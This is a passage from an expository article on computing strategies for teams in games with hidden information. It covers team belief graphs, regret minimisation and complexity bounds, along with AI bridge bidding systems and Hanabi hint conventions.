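This refinement can save a lot of work. Carminati and colleagues built a family of games in which chance picks a number and the team's early actions rule out some possibilities. With 16 starting numbers, their graph of beliefs had about 1,000 connections, compared with 30 million in a version that did not account for what the plan ruled out.

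### Merging identical beliefs

The belief game is a tree, so it stores a separate copy of a position for every sequence of prescriptions that leads there. Suppose the bit is 0, Cara announces 0 and Dan guesses 0. This can happen whether Cara's prescription is to tell the truth or to always announce 0. The two prescriptions lead to different beliefs at Dan's turn, but to the same position at Otto's turn, and everything that can happen afterwards is the same.

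The team belief DAG, or TB-DAG, stores such a position only once. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a diagram of points and arrows in which different routes may meet but no route leads back to an earlier point. Each team has its own graph. Each point where the coordinator decides is a belief, and each arrow leaving it is a prescription.

The saving grows with the length of the game. Suppose the signalling game restarts whenever it reaches one particular ending of this kind. After ten rounds, the tree contains 2^10 = 1,024 copies of the same position, while the graph contains one. The algorithm builds the graph directly from the original game, without building the tree first. Whenever it reaches a belief it has already stored, it adds an arrow to the existing point.

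In liar's dice with three players a side and two-sided dice, there are again 12 possible bids. The original game has 524,225 positions, and the belief game has about 5.9 billion. The two teams' graphs together have fewer than 850,000 arrows.

### Learning from regret

A graph describes what a team can do, but the algorithm must still find the best probabilities. Carminati and colleagues use regret minimisation, in which two computer players improve by playing each other repeatedly.

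After each round, a player calculates each action's regret, which is how much more the player would have earned in total by always using that action. In a simple version called regret matching, the player then chooses among the actions with positive regret, each with a probability proportional to its regret.

One example is the version of matching pennies in which three tails score 2 and three heads score 1. With shared randomness, the team chooses between two heads and two tails. Suppose both sides start with equal probabilities and calculate average scores instead of flipping coins.

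| Round | Team's chance of heads | Otto's chance of heads | Team's score | Team's regrets (heads, tails) | Otto's regrets (heads, tails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, −1/4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3/4, 1/4 | 1/4, −9/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 1, −1/2 | 1/4, −2 |

In round 1, always showing tails would have earned the team 1 instead of 3/4, so tails has a regret of 1/4. The team therefore shows tails in round 2. Otto has switched to heads, so the team scores nothing and its regret for heads rises to 3/4. In round 3, the team shows heads three times as often as tails.

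The strategies in single rounds may keep swinging back and forth, but their averages approach a solution. Over these three rounds, the team showed heads with an average probability of 5/12, and Otto showed heads with an average probability of 5/6. The team's average strategy guarantees it at least 5/12, and Otto's average strategy limits the team to at most 5/6. The true value, 2/3, lies between these bounds.

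The gap between these two numbers is 5/12, which is also the sum of the players' largest regrets, 1 + 1/4, divided by the number of rounds. The two are equal in every two-player zero-sum game because one player's score is the other's loss, so the actual scores cancel when we add the regrets. This leaves the difference between the best that each side could do against the other's average strategy.

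Regret matching keeps each player's total regret below a multiple of the square root of the number of rounds. The gap therefore shrinks at least as fast as one over that square root. In the worst case, making the gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds.

For sequential games, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) runs a separate calculation at every decision point, working backwards from the endings to find what each action is worth. It weights each result by the probability that chance and the opponent's actions would lead to it if the player tried to reach that decision point.

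Each decision on a team's graph is a choice between prescriptions. Several routes may lead to one belief, so the algorithm adds up the probabilities of those routes and passes the belief's value back along each one. Carminati and colleagues prove that this produces the same strategies in every round as running CFR on the belief game, but the work in each round is proportional to the number of arrows in the graphs rather than the number of positions in the tree. Their experiments use a faster variant that treats the last round as a forecast of the next and gives later rounds more weight in the average.

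### Information complexity

The size of the graph depends mainly on how much the teammates' information differs. Carminati and colleagues measure this with a number k, the information complexity. At each point in the game, they count the private situations each teammate might be in, given the team's common knowledge, and add these counts together. The largest total is k. It covers the whole team, whereas k in the tiger problem was the number of possibilities for one member.

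In liar's dice with two players a side, the bids are common knowledge within the team and each teammate may have rolled any of three faces, so k is 3 + 3 = 6. With three players a side and two-sided dice, k is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. In the signalling game, k is 2 + 1 = 3, because Cara may have seen either of two bits and Dan has heard one announcement. If all teammates always have the same information, k is 1 and the team is equivalent to an ordinary player with perfect recall.

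Only each teammate's latest information set counts towards k, since a player who forgets nothing can work out the earlier ones from it. k also adds the teammates' possible information sets instead of multiplying them, so it can be small even when the game is huge. But a prescription assigns an action to each of these sets, so the number of prescriptions can be exponential in k.

Suppose each position has at most b available actions and the game lasts at most d moves. Each move in the original game becomes three in the belief game. The two coordinators have at most b^k prescriptions each, and chance has at most b actions, so each original move allows at most b^(2k+1) combinations. The belief game therefore has at most b^(d(2k+1)) positions. It can grow roughly this fast, because Carminati and colleagues construct games whose belief games have at least b^(2k(d−4)) positions.

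The graph removes d from the exponent. If the original game has |H| positions, each team's graph has at most |H|(b + 1)^(k+1) arrows. The base is b + 1 because each situation either receives one of b actions or never arises.

For a game with two actions at each point, ten moves and k = 6, the bound for the belief game is 2^130, or about 10^39. The original game has at most 2,047 positions, so the bound for the graph is 2,047 × 3^7, or about 4.5 million.

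When teammates see all of each other's actions, as in liar's dice, a computer can reduce the calculation further by numbering the 12 available actions in binary and replacing one choice among 12 with up to four choices between 0 and 1. This makes the game slightly longer but reduces b to 2 for the players. For k = 6, the factor multiplying |H| falls from 13^7, or about 63 million, to less than 10,000, even allowing for the extra moves.

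The method is still far from handling full-sized games such as Texas hold'em. A player's two private cards can form 1,326 different hands, so k is at most 2,652 when two players face two others. That is tiny compared with the size of the game, since even the two-player version without betting limits has more than 10^160 endings. But the graph's bound for hold'em contains 3^2,652, a number with more than 1,200 digits.

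### Graphs against column generation

Carminati and colleagues compared their method with an improved version of column generation, which builds a list of envelopes by repeatedly adding a best joint plan. Both methods could use 60 gigabytes of memory and run for up to six hours. The table shows results for two players against one, and solving times are the times taken to reach an error of 0.0001.

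| Game | Positions | k | Information sets of the two-player team | Building the graphs | Solving on the graphs | Column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, 2 ranks, up to five bets per round | 1,299,005 | 4 | 99,168 | 18 seconds | 25 seconds | more than 6 hours |
| Liar's dice, four-sided dice | 524,225 | 8 | 10,924 | 63 seconds | 88 seconds | 3 hours 19 minutes |
| Leduc, 5 ranks, one bet per round | 98,606 | 10 | 1,240 | 16 seconds | 5 seconds | 28 minutes |
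| Kuhn, 8 cards | 8,401 | 16 | 64 | 66 seconds | 32 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Kuhn, 12 cards | 33,001 | 24 | 96 | out of memory | – | 1.4 seconds |

The graph method solved the largest game in the table, Leduc with two ranks, but ran out of memory on twelve-card Kuhn poker, even though the Leduc game has almost 40 times as many positions. Each teammate has only two possible private cards in the Leduc game, however long the betting lasts, compared with 12 in twelve-card Kuhn poker.

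The size of the team's graph quickly becomes a problem as cards are added to Kuhn poker. The graph has 6,711 arrows with four cards, about 337,000 with six and 15.6 million with eight. Each extra pair of cards multiplies the number by roughly 50, so at this rate the twelve-card graph would have tens of billions.

Column generation doesn't list every prescription, so a large k does it little harm by itself. But it has to search for complete joint plans, and the number of these grows exponentially with the number of information sets. The team has 96 information sets in twelve-card Kuhn poker and almost 100,000 in the largest Leduc game. Longer betting is therefore the main difficulty for column generation, and a larger deck is the main difficulty for the graph method. Carminati and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by building only part of the graph at a time.

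The column generation program could handle only two players against one, so it provides no comparison for larger teams. The graph method solved the game with two-sided dice for all three ways of dividing six players into two teams. Each version has 524,225 positions.

| Teams | k | Arrows in both graphs | Building the graphs | Solving | Value to the team that opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three against three | 6 | 847,790 | 11 seconds | 4 seconds | 0.072 |
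| Four against two | 8 | 2,090,263 | 17 seconds | 11 seconds | 0.265 |
| Five against one | 10 | 7,401,435 | 31 seconds | 71 seconds | 0.333 |

The even match was the easiest to solve, although both sides had to coordinate. Each team needs its own graph, so the total size is the sum of the two. Moving players to the larger team makes its graph grow faster than the smaller team's graph shrinks. With five against one, the single player's graph has 5,550 arrows, and the five teammates' graph has 7.4 million.

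The game with two players a side and three-sided dice took 27 seconds to build and 5 seconds to solve. Its value to the opening team is 0.200. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, Cara and Dan win 60% of their games when both teams play optimally. With three players a side and two-sided dice, the opening team wins about 54% of its games.

### Why an opposing team makes the problem harder

The graph method's speed in these games doesn't change the worst case. *Team Belief DAG* classifies how hard it is to calculate a team's value when the input is the complete game tree.

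| What the team may share | Against one player | Against another team |
|---|---|---|
| Shared randomness (TMECor) | NP-complete | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Separate randomness only (TME) | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

Both new classes are defined by what a computer can do in polynomial time if it can use a perfect solver for NP problems. Δ₂ᴾ ("Delta-2") contains the problems it can solve, and Σ₂ᴾ ("Sigma-2") contains the problems for which it can check a proposed solution. Researchers expect NP to be smaller than Δ₂ᴾ and Δ₂ᴾ to be smaller than Σ₂ᴾ, but nobody has proved either.

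A computer can easily check what a team's strategy guarantees against Otto alone. If he has a partner, Petra, even this check is NP-hard, because it requires finding the best joint plan for the two of them.

With shared randomness, an algorithm can search for a mixture of joint plans that the opposing team cannot beat. It proposes a mixture and uses the solver to compute the opposing team's best response. If that response beats the mixture, the algorithm rules out that mixture, along with many others that fail for the same reason, and tries another. The set of possible mixtures is convex, so the algorithm needs only a polynomial number of attempts.

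With separate randomness, the set is not convex, and no such shortcut is known. The computer can test a proposed strategy by checking whether any response beats it, but it has no efficient way to search for the strategy. Carminati and colleagues show that this search is as hard as deciding whether one group of true-or-false variables, X, can be set so that a formula is true for every setting of another group, Y.

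Their proof turns the formula into a game with three players on each side. Chance privately gives each member of the first team a variable from X and each member of the second team a variable from Y. Each player answers true or false. A team suffers a large penalty if two of its members give different answers for the same variable, so each team does best to agree beforehand on an answer for every variable. The first team scores a point if the six answers are enough to make the formula true. It can guarantee a positive score only if some assignment of values to X makes the formula true for every assignment to Y.

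### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The graph method takes time exponential in k. Carminati and colleagues gave two reasons to think that another algorithm could improve on this only to a limited extent, but the first reason no longer holds.

It relied on 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for n variables to satisfy every clause in a list. Each clause names a value for each of three variables, and is satisfied if at least one of them has its named value. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least 2^(cn), for some fixed positive c. This would rule out any algorithm that runs in time 2^o(n), which grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every positive c.

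The proof turns 3-SAT into a game for Cara and Dan with no opponent. Chance picks a clause and one of its three variables. Cara sees only the variable and calls it true or false. Dan then sees only the clause and picks one of its variables. They win if Dan picks the variable that Cara saw and her answer satisfies the clause.

Dan picks the right variable a third of the time. The team can therefore win a third of its games if Cara can assign answers to the variables that satisfy every clause, and must win less often otherwise. The information complexity k of this game is n, the number of variables. An algorithm that solved team games in time 2^o(k), multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the game, would therefore solve 3-SAT in time 2^o(n). If ETH is true, no such algorithm exists.

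In October 2026, OpenAI refuted ETH. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^O(n log log n/√(log n)). This exponent grows more slowly than n, so the lower bound of Carminati and colleagues has lost its support. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, also with a computer-checked proof.

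The refutation does not give a faster algorithm for team games. The proof turns 3-SAT problems into team games, but a fast method for team games would have to turn the games into 3-SAT problems. This is possible for a team game without an opponent, but the translation may need far more than k variables. Fortnow notes that, for the same reason, the new algorithm does not help solve the travelling salesman problem faster. He also points out that the consequences researchers drew from ETH may still be true even though ETH is false.

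The practical effect is even smaller. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

The second lower bound of Carminati and colleagues uses a different conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1]. Under this conjecture, no algorithm can find cliques of k points, which are groups of k points in a network that are all directly linked to each other, in time f(k) multiplied by a fixed polynomial in the size of the network. This holds however fast the function f grows.

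Carminati and colleagues turn this search into another game without an opponent. Cara and Dan each receive a random number from 1 to k, and each names a point without hearing the other. They win if they name the same point when their numbers match, or two linked points when their numbers differ. They can win every time only if they have agreed beforehand on a clique of k points, one for each number.

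This game has an information complexity of at most 2k. If the conjecture is true, no algorithm can solve all team games in time equal to a function of their information complexity multiplied by a polynomial in |H|. The number of actions, b, must then appear in the exponential part, as it does in the graph's bound. Replacing one large choice with several small ones does not avoid this dependence on b, because it requires teammates to see each other's actions, which they do not in this game.

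ETH used to be a reason to believe this conjecture. Chen, Eickmeyer and Flum state in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Parameterized Clique Problem* that ETH implies no algorithm of this kind can find cliques. This argument no longer supports the conjecture because ETH is false.

The conjecture remains unproved. According to *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability*, it implies P ≠ NP, so a proof would also settle that open problem. The refutation of ETH does not disprove the conjecture, because nobody has shown that a 2^o(n) algorithm for 3-SAT would give a fast algorithm for cliques; only the reverse is known. The second lower bound therefore still rests on its original assumption, which now has less evidence for it. The classifications in the complexity table do not depend on ETH, so they are unchanged.

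## Bridge: informing a partner through bids that everyone hears

Bridge, like liar's dice, sets one pair against another and requires each bid to be higher than the last. A bridge bid is a promise to win a certain number of tricks in the card play that follows, rather than a claim about dice already rolled. The pair that bids highest must then try to win that many tricks.

### The auction and the play

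Cara and Dan sit opposite each other, with Otto and Petra between them. Each holds 13 of the 52 cards and cannot see the others' hands. *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information* (Tian, Gong and Jiang, 2020) summarises the rules. The game begins with an auction, in which the players take turns to make one of 38 calls. Of these, 35 are bids, which name a level from 1 to 7 and either a suit or "no-trump". Within a level, bids rank from lowest to highest as clubs, diamonds, hearts, spades, no-trump. The other calls are pass, double (which raises the stakes on an opponent's bid) and redouble (which raises them again). Once someone has bid, three passes in a row end the auction, and the last bid becomes the contract.

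The play consists of 13 tricks, and each player contributes one card to each trick. The highest card of the suit led wins, unless someone plays a trump, a card of the suit named in the contract. A contract at level 1 requires seven tricks, and each further level requires one more. The declarer, one member of the pair that won the auction, plays both of the pair's hands after her partner lays his cards face up. High contracts earn large bonuses, and failed contracts lose points. During the auction, each pair therefore tries to work out how many tricks its 26 cards can win, and with which trumps.

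### Hands and auctions

A player can hold any of 635,013,559,600 hands, and there are about 5.4 × 10^28 ways to deal all four. Once Cara has seen her own cards, Dan can still hold any of about 8.1 billion hands.

We can count the possible auctions by first counting what can happen between one bid and the next. Without a double, there can be zero, one or two passes, which gives 3 possibilities. Either opponent can double, which adds 2 × 3 = 6, and either member of the bidding pair can then redouble, which adds 2 × 2 × 3 = 12, for a total of 21. An auction can start in four ways, with zero to three passes before the first bid, and finish in seven ways after the last. A particular set of j bids therefore allows 4 × 21^(j−1) × 7 auctions. Summing over all sets of bids gives about 1.3 × 10^47 auctions.

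The methods from the earlier games are infeasible with numbers this large. A complete agreement about Cara's opening call alone must assign one of 36 calls to every possible hand, so the number of possible agreements has almost a trillion digits. The information complexity k, which was 6 in the smaller games of liar's dice, is about 1.27 trillion here.

### How a bid informs and commits

Partners agree in advance on what their calls mean. Many bidding systems measure a hand in high-card points, with 4 for an ace, 3 for a king, 2 for a queen and 1 for a jack. In Standard American Yellow Card (SAYC), a simple and widely used system, an opening bid of one heart shows at least 12 points and at least five hearts. If Cara opens one heart and Dan has four hearts and 13 points, he knows that the pair has at least nine hearts and 25 of the 40 points, and he can bid four hearts, which requires ten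 tricks. But Cara's bid also commits her to winning seven tricks with hearts as trumps if everyone else passes, whatever Dan holds.

A bid may also have an artificial meaning. An opening bid of two clubs in SAYC shows at least 22 points, regardless of how many clubs the bidder holds. Dan normally has to answer even with a very weak hand, because a pass could leave Cara playing with clubs as trumps when she has hardly any.

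Each bid also uses up room for later ones. Suppose Otto and Petra always pass, and Cara and Dan want to stop at four spades or lower. After an opening bid of one club, 18 higher bids remain within that limit, so the auction can continue in 2^18 = 262,144 ways. After an opening bid of two hearts, 11 bids remain, which leaves only 2,048 ways. Two hearts takes the same room away from the opponents, making it harder for them to find their best contract. Tian and colleagues explain that this is why the bid, which once showed a very strong hand with hearts, now usually shows a weak hand with many hearts.

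### Agreements that the opponents may know

A TMECor depends on hiding from the opponents which plan the team drew, but bridge players are not allowed to keep that secret. Law 40 of the World Bridge Federation's current rules, the *2017 Laws of Duplicate Bridge* (in the English text published by PZBS, the Polish bridge federation), requires a pair to disclose what its calls mean. If a failure to disclose harms the opponents, they are entitled to an adjusted score, and repeated failures can lead to penalties.

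National bodies add detailed rules. The English Bridge Union's *Blue Book* (2022), for example, covers the cards on which pairs list their agreements and the alerts that draw attention to certain calls. Since 2017, according to the Welsh Bridge Union, a call must also have the same meaning whichever partner makes it.

Law 73 calls prearranged communication by methods outside the Laws "the gravest possible offense". In a commentary on the 2017 edition, NZ Bridge recalls the discovery in 2015 that some world-class players had apparently been communicating this way.

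Disclosure removes the benefit of shared randomness. If the opponents know which envelope the team has drawn, they can respond to each plan separately. The team's guarantee is then an average of the individual plans' guarantees, so it cannot exceed the best of them. Each teammate may still randomise privately, so the most the team can guarantee is the TME value. Disclosure would reduce the team's value from 0 to −1/2 in the signalling game, where Cara announces a bit, and from 1/2 to 1/4 in matching pennies.

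The Laws do allow private randomness. Cara may depart from the system to mislead the opponents, provided that Dan has no more reason than they do to expect it. Honest bids are also more useful in bridge than in the signalling game. Otto and Petra hear the same information as Dan, but he can combine it with his own cards to choose a contract for the pair.

### How hard it is to find the best bidding

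In *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020) treat each bridge partnership as one forgetful player, as in liar's dice. If such a player randomises at each decision, computing the payoff it can guarantee is at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem, which is to decide whether a sum of square roots, such as √5 + √11 + √23, is at most a given whole number. Nobody knows whether this problem is in NP, because telling two very close values apart might require an enormous number of digits.

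The proof starts from matching pennies with unequal prizes. With prizes of 2 and 1, the team's value was 6 − 4√2, and other prizes produce other square roots. Gimbert and colleagues then combine many such games into one that begins with a random choice among them, so its value contains a sum of square roots.

Without randomisation, the difficulty of finding a pair's best plan depends on the number of possible deals, K. If the opponents always pass, a computer can find the plan in time proportional to n^K, where n is the number of positions in the game tree. This is polynomial when K is fixed, but in bridge K is about 5.4 × 10^28. If both pairs bid, the problem is NP-complete even for a fixed K.

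Gimbert and colleagues also study a simplified auction in which each player receives a secret and may pass or bid a number from 1 to n. They state that if every player must pass from the second turn onwards, a computer can find the best guarantee in |H|(n + 1)^4 steps, where |H| is the number of possible deals. Their argument has a gap because they count the first player's strategies by multiplying the number of secrets she might hold by n + 1, but a strategy must specify a pass or a bid for every secret. With two secrets and bids up to 5, she has 6² = 36 strategies instead of 12, and the number grows exponentially with the number of secrets.

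The restriction can also prevent the partners from sharing enough information. In one of the paper's examples, the first player bids 2 to show a spade, her partner bids 3 to show that he has one too, and she then bids 4, the best contract. She could not bid 4 if she had to pass at her second turn.

### Why one partner cannot change a convention alone

A small game from Tian and colleagues shows why conventions are hard to improve. Cara and Dan each receive a number from 0 to 3, with all 16 combinations equally likely. Starting with Cara, they take turns bidding 1, 2 or 4, each bid higher than the last, until one of them passes. They score the final bid if their numbers add up to at least that much, and nothing otherwise.

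Suppose they use a straightforward convention. Cara opens with 1 if she holds 0 or 1, and with 2 if she holds 2 or 3. Dan passes if he holds 0 or 1. If he holds 2 or 3, he raises an opening bid of 1 to 2, or of 2 to 4. Cara then passes. They score 35 points in total over the 16 combinations, and neither can improve this total by changing only their own strategy.

In a better convention, Cara opens with 1 when she holds 3, her strongest hand, to leave more room for later bids, and raises to 4 if Dan bids 2. Dan now answers a bid of 1 with 2 even when he holds only 1.

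| Who adopts the new convention | Total over 16 combinations | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 35 | 2.1875 |
| Only Cara | 33 | 2.0625 |
| Only Dan | 35 | 2.1875 |
| Both | 36 | 2.25 |

If only Cara changes, Dan sometimes passes her low bid when the pair could have scored more. If only Dan changes, he gains a point when Cara holds 1 and loses one when she holds 0. The pair benefits only if both change, and the resulting average of 2.25 equals the best that Tian and colleagues know of for this game.

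### Joint policy search

Tian and colleagues' method, joint policy search, tries changes to several linked decisions at once. It also calculates the gain from each combination without evaluating the whole game again. In the small game, it could find the better convention as follows:

1. For the old convention, calculate the probability of reaching each position and the average score from there. The convention needs an instruction even for positions that never arise. Suppose it already tells Cara to raise to 4 if she holds 3, has opened with 1 and hears 2.
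2. Try a change to one decision. When Cara holds 3, let her open with 1 instead of 2. If the rest of the old convention stays in place, she scores 1, 1, 4 and 4 against Dan's four possible numbers, where she used to score 2, 2, 4 and 4. Each combination has probability 1/16, so this contributes −2/16.
3. Move on to a decision that can follow the new action, and try a change there too. When Dan holds 1 and hears 1, let him bid 2 instead of passing. Cara may now hold 0, 1 or 3, and the score changes by −1, +1 or +3. This contributes 3/16.
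4. Add the contributions. The total gain is 1/16, which is the difference between 2.25 and 2.1875.
5. After trying other combinations in the same way, keep the best one, or the old convention if none is better.

For each position where the action changes, the algorithm multiplies the probability of reaching that position under the new convention by how much the new action changes the average score if everyone follows the old convention afterwards. Adding up these products gives the exact gain.

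To see why, imagine that Cara and Dan play by the new convention while an observer keeps updating an estimate of their score based on the old convention. The estimate starts at the old average and ends at the actual score, so the gain is the average total of the updates. The updates average zero wherever the players still follow the old instructions, so only the new actions contribute to the gain.

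Dan's change has to be evaluated with the new probabilities. Under the old convention, Cara never opens with 1 when she holds 3, so a method that used the old probabilities would count only the −1 and the +1. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) evaluates each player's changes against the other players' old strategies, so it would not count the benefit.

If a game has S positions and the algorithm tries M combinations of changes, the work is proportional to S + M, rather than the S × M required to replay the whole game for each combination. In a version of the bidding game with numbers up to 15, one round of the search took about 20 seconds, compared with 260 seconds for the exhaustive method.

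In a purely cooperative game, joint policy search never makes the team worse off, but it can still miss the best convention. In the larger bidding game, it raised CFR's average score from 10.47 to 10.56, still below the best known score of 10.75. Evaluating only a random sample of positions removes the guarantee that the team won't do worse, but sometimes helps the search escape a poor convention. With enough samples, the score in the larger game rose to 10.61.

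### From the small game to bridge

Full bridge has too many positions to list, so Tian and colleagues combined a sampled version of the search with a neural network. The network first learned to bid by playing against itself. During further training, the program paused in a small share of games to search over one player's call and her partner's next call. For each pair, it sampled five replies by the opponent who bids between the partners, and five continuations of the auction for each reply. The network then learned from the best calls found. The guarantee does not carry over to bridge because there are opponents and the search relies on samples.

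To avoid playing out the cards, the researchers scored each contract with a double-dummy solver, a program that calculates how many tricks each side would win if everyone could see all four hands. They measured results in International Match Points (IMPs). Two tables play the same deal, with each team holding the North–South cards at one table and the East–West cards at the other, and the difference between the two scores converts to between 0 and 24 IMPs. Tian and colleagues put the gap between a top professional team and an advanced amateur team at about 1.5 IMPs per deal.

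The system with joint search won by 0.66 IMPs per deal against ten other networks trained by self-play. The same network won by 0.27 after further training without search, and by 0.37 when the search changed only one player's call. Results got worse when both partners tried random new calls at the same time, so the benefit of joint search did not come from more experimentation alone.

The main test was against WBridge5, a program that has won the world computer championship several times. The system won by 0.63 IMPs per deal over 1,000 deals, with a standard error of 0.22. This is good evidence that it bid better than WBridge5 under double-dummy scoring, but weaker evidence that search helped. The network without search had won by 0.29 IMPs per deal, with the same standard error, and the best version with search had trained for longer.

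The system invented its own conventions, and its opening bids were much more aggressive than those of SAYC.

| Opening bid | Meaning in SAYC | What the trained network usually held |
|---|---|---|
| One heart | 12 or more points, at least 5 hearts | 4–16 points, 4–6 hearts |
| One no-trump | 15–17 points, evenly spread suits | 12–17 points, evenly spread suits |
| Two clubs | 22 or more points | 6–13 points, at least 5 clubs |
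| Two hearts | 5–11 points, at least 6 hearts | 8–15 points, at least 5 hearts |

Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair, because WBridge5 follows human conventions and bids for real card play instead of double-dummy scores. Human opponents could also have asked what the network's unusual bids meant.

### Later bidding systems

In *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI*, Kita, Koyamada and colleagues (2024) obtained a higher score with simpler methods. They first trained a network to imitate 12.8 million calls that WBridge5 made using SAYC, then improved it through reinforcement learning against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. They compared their result with those of Tian's group and three others: Rong and colleagues (2019), who started from human games; Gong and colleagues (2019), who used only self-play; and Lockhart and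 colleagues (2020), who added search to a network trained by imitation.

| System | Average win over WBridge5, in IMPs per deal | Standard error | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rong and colleagues | 0.25 | not given | 64 |
| Gong and colleagues | 0.41 | 0.27 | 64 |
| Tian and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.22 | 1,000 |
| Lockhart and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.05 | 10,000 |
| Kita and colleagues | 1.24 | 0.19 | 1,000 |

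The two results from only 64 deals are too uncertain to rank, and the systems did not play each other. Kita and colleagues also question whether WBridge5 is still strong enough to be a useful benchmark.

Without imitation, their network could not beat WBridge5, even with twice as much reinforcement learning, and they could not reproduce Gong and colleagues' success with self-play alone. Two beginners who learn only from each other have to discover together useful meanings for their calls, whereas imitation gives both the same working system from the start.

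Identical partners also make the task easier. In the World Bridge Federation's *22nd World Computer-Bridge Championship* (2018), each team consisted of four copies of one program, so no program had to adapt to a partner with different conventions.

### NukkAI's match against champions

In March 2022, the French company NukkAI announced that its program NooK had beaten eight world champions in Paris. The match tested only card play, with no bidding, and the humans and NooK started from the same predetermined contracts (ZME Science, 2022). According to Imperial College London's *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players*, each champion played both their own and the dummy's cards against two robot defenders. NooK outscored the champion in 67 of the 80 sets of ten deals.

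The champions and NooK therefore never played against each other, and NooK never had to defend. It also had no partner to inform, since the declarer controls both of the pair's hands. Noam Brown, then a researcher at Meta, raised similar objections in Fortune (2022), calling bidding the hardest part and noting that NooK had not played with humans. The match showed that a program could outplay champions as declarer against those robots, but declaring is a single-player problem with hidden information.

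### The level of play in 2025 and 2026

Card play has continued to improve. *Set-Based Retrograde Analysis* (2025) solves every ending with seven tricks left, assuming all cards are visible. There are about 10^30 such endings, counting each choice of trumps separately. The algorithm groups endings that must have the same result, for example because they differ only in low cards that cannot win a trick, and stores the solutions in 1.4 tebibytes. The researchers plan to extend the database to full deals, which would let them test bidding systems on huge numbers of hands at once.

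The same paper concludes that bidding has made virtually no progress since 1996. This is hard to reconcile with the results against WBridge5, although those results rely on one ageing opponent and mostly on double-dummy scoring. In 2024, Kita and colleagues knew of no AI that had consistently outperformed top human bridge players.

In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model write search programs for many games, along with rules of thumb for each game. The model did not play the games itself. Across more than 400 games and simulated environments, the search methods it wrote consistently ranked near the top against 15 established ones. An overall ranking across so many games does not show how well such a program would bid in bridge.

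## Hanabi: a limited supply of hints

Hanabi is a card game in which two to five players form a single team with no opponent. Each player sees everyone's cards except her own and depends on her teammates to learn what she holds, but the rules limit how much the players may tell each other.

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5 in each colour. Players hold five cards each, or four in teams of four or five. The team builds one stack per colour in order from 1 to 5 and scores a point for every card on the stacks, up to 25.

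On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- give a hint, which uses up one of the team's eight hint tokens. She names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. At least one card must match.
- discard a card, which recovers a token
- play a card. If it is the next one in its colour, it goes on the stack. If not, the team loses one of its three lives.

A team that loses all three lives scores 0. Otherwise the game ends when the stacks are complete, or when everyone has had one more turn after the deck runs out.

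Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints. It starts with eight hint tokens and can recover four by completing stacks, since completing the fifth ends the game. Of the 25 cards the team doesn't need, at least eight are still in the players' hands at the end, so discards can recover at most 17. Naming the colour and rank of 25 cards one at a time would take 50 hints.

### What a hint conveys beyond its literal content

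*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) calculates exactly what a player can conclude from the literal content of hints. In one example, a player knows that a card is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3, so only the red 2 and the blue 4 are playable. The card could be any of eight copies that the player cannot see, and three of those are playable, so by this calculation playing it fails with probability 5/8.

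This calculation leaves out the partner's reason for choosing the hint. Suppose Cara and Dan have a convention that a hinted card is playable. When Cara gives a hint about one of Dan's cards, he can play it safely, even though the hint's literal meaning alone leaves a 5/8 chance of failure.

The convention gap is the average literal probability of failure minus the actual failure rate. For pairs of people on the website hanab.live, Fukushima and colleagues found a gap of 26.2 percentage points. The cards these people played failed 5.3% of the time. If they had always played the card with the lowest literal risk on those turns, 15.6% would have failed.

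A player can learn about a card from a hint that doesn't point it out. Bard and colleagues describe a tactic called the finesse. Suppose Cara, Dan and Ella play in that order, the white stack has reached 1 and the red stack is empty. Ella holds the red 2, and Dan's newest card is the red 1. Cara tells Ella that she has a 2. Dan can see that Ella will probably mistake it for the white 2 and play it. He concludes that Cara gave the hint because he holds the red 1, so he plays his newest card. Ella can then play her red 2, and the team has played two cards using one token.

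### One hint for four teammates

Cox and colleagues (2015), in *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display*, found a much more efficient code in a puzzle about hats. Five people each wear a red or a blue hat and see every hat but their own. They take turns guessing their own colour aloud. The first says "blue" if she sees an odd number of blue hats and "red" if she sees an even number. Each of the others works out their own colour by comparing this answer with the hats on the other three listeners. The first person is right half the time, and the other four are always right.

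In five-player Hanabi, a player's hand takes the place of the hat in a hat-guessing game. Fixed rules assign each hand a recommendation, such as playing its lowest playable card, and each recommendation has a number from 0 to 7. Every hint also has a number, which depends on who receives it and whether it names a rank or a colour.

| Number | Recommendation | Hint that sends the number |
|---|---|---|
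| 0, 1, 2, 3 | Play card 1, 2, 3 or 4 | Name a rank to the 1st, 2nd, 3rd or 4th player on the left |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | Discard card 1, 2, 3 or 4 | Name a colour to the 1st, 2nd, 3rd or 4th player on the left |

In Cox and colleagues' example, the player whose turn it is sees hands with the numbers 0, 4, 0 and 2. These add up to 6, so she names a colour to the third player on her left. Each listener then subtracts the other three listeners' numbers from 6.

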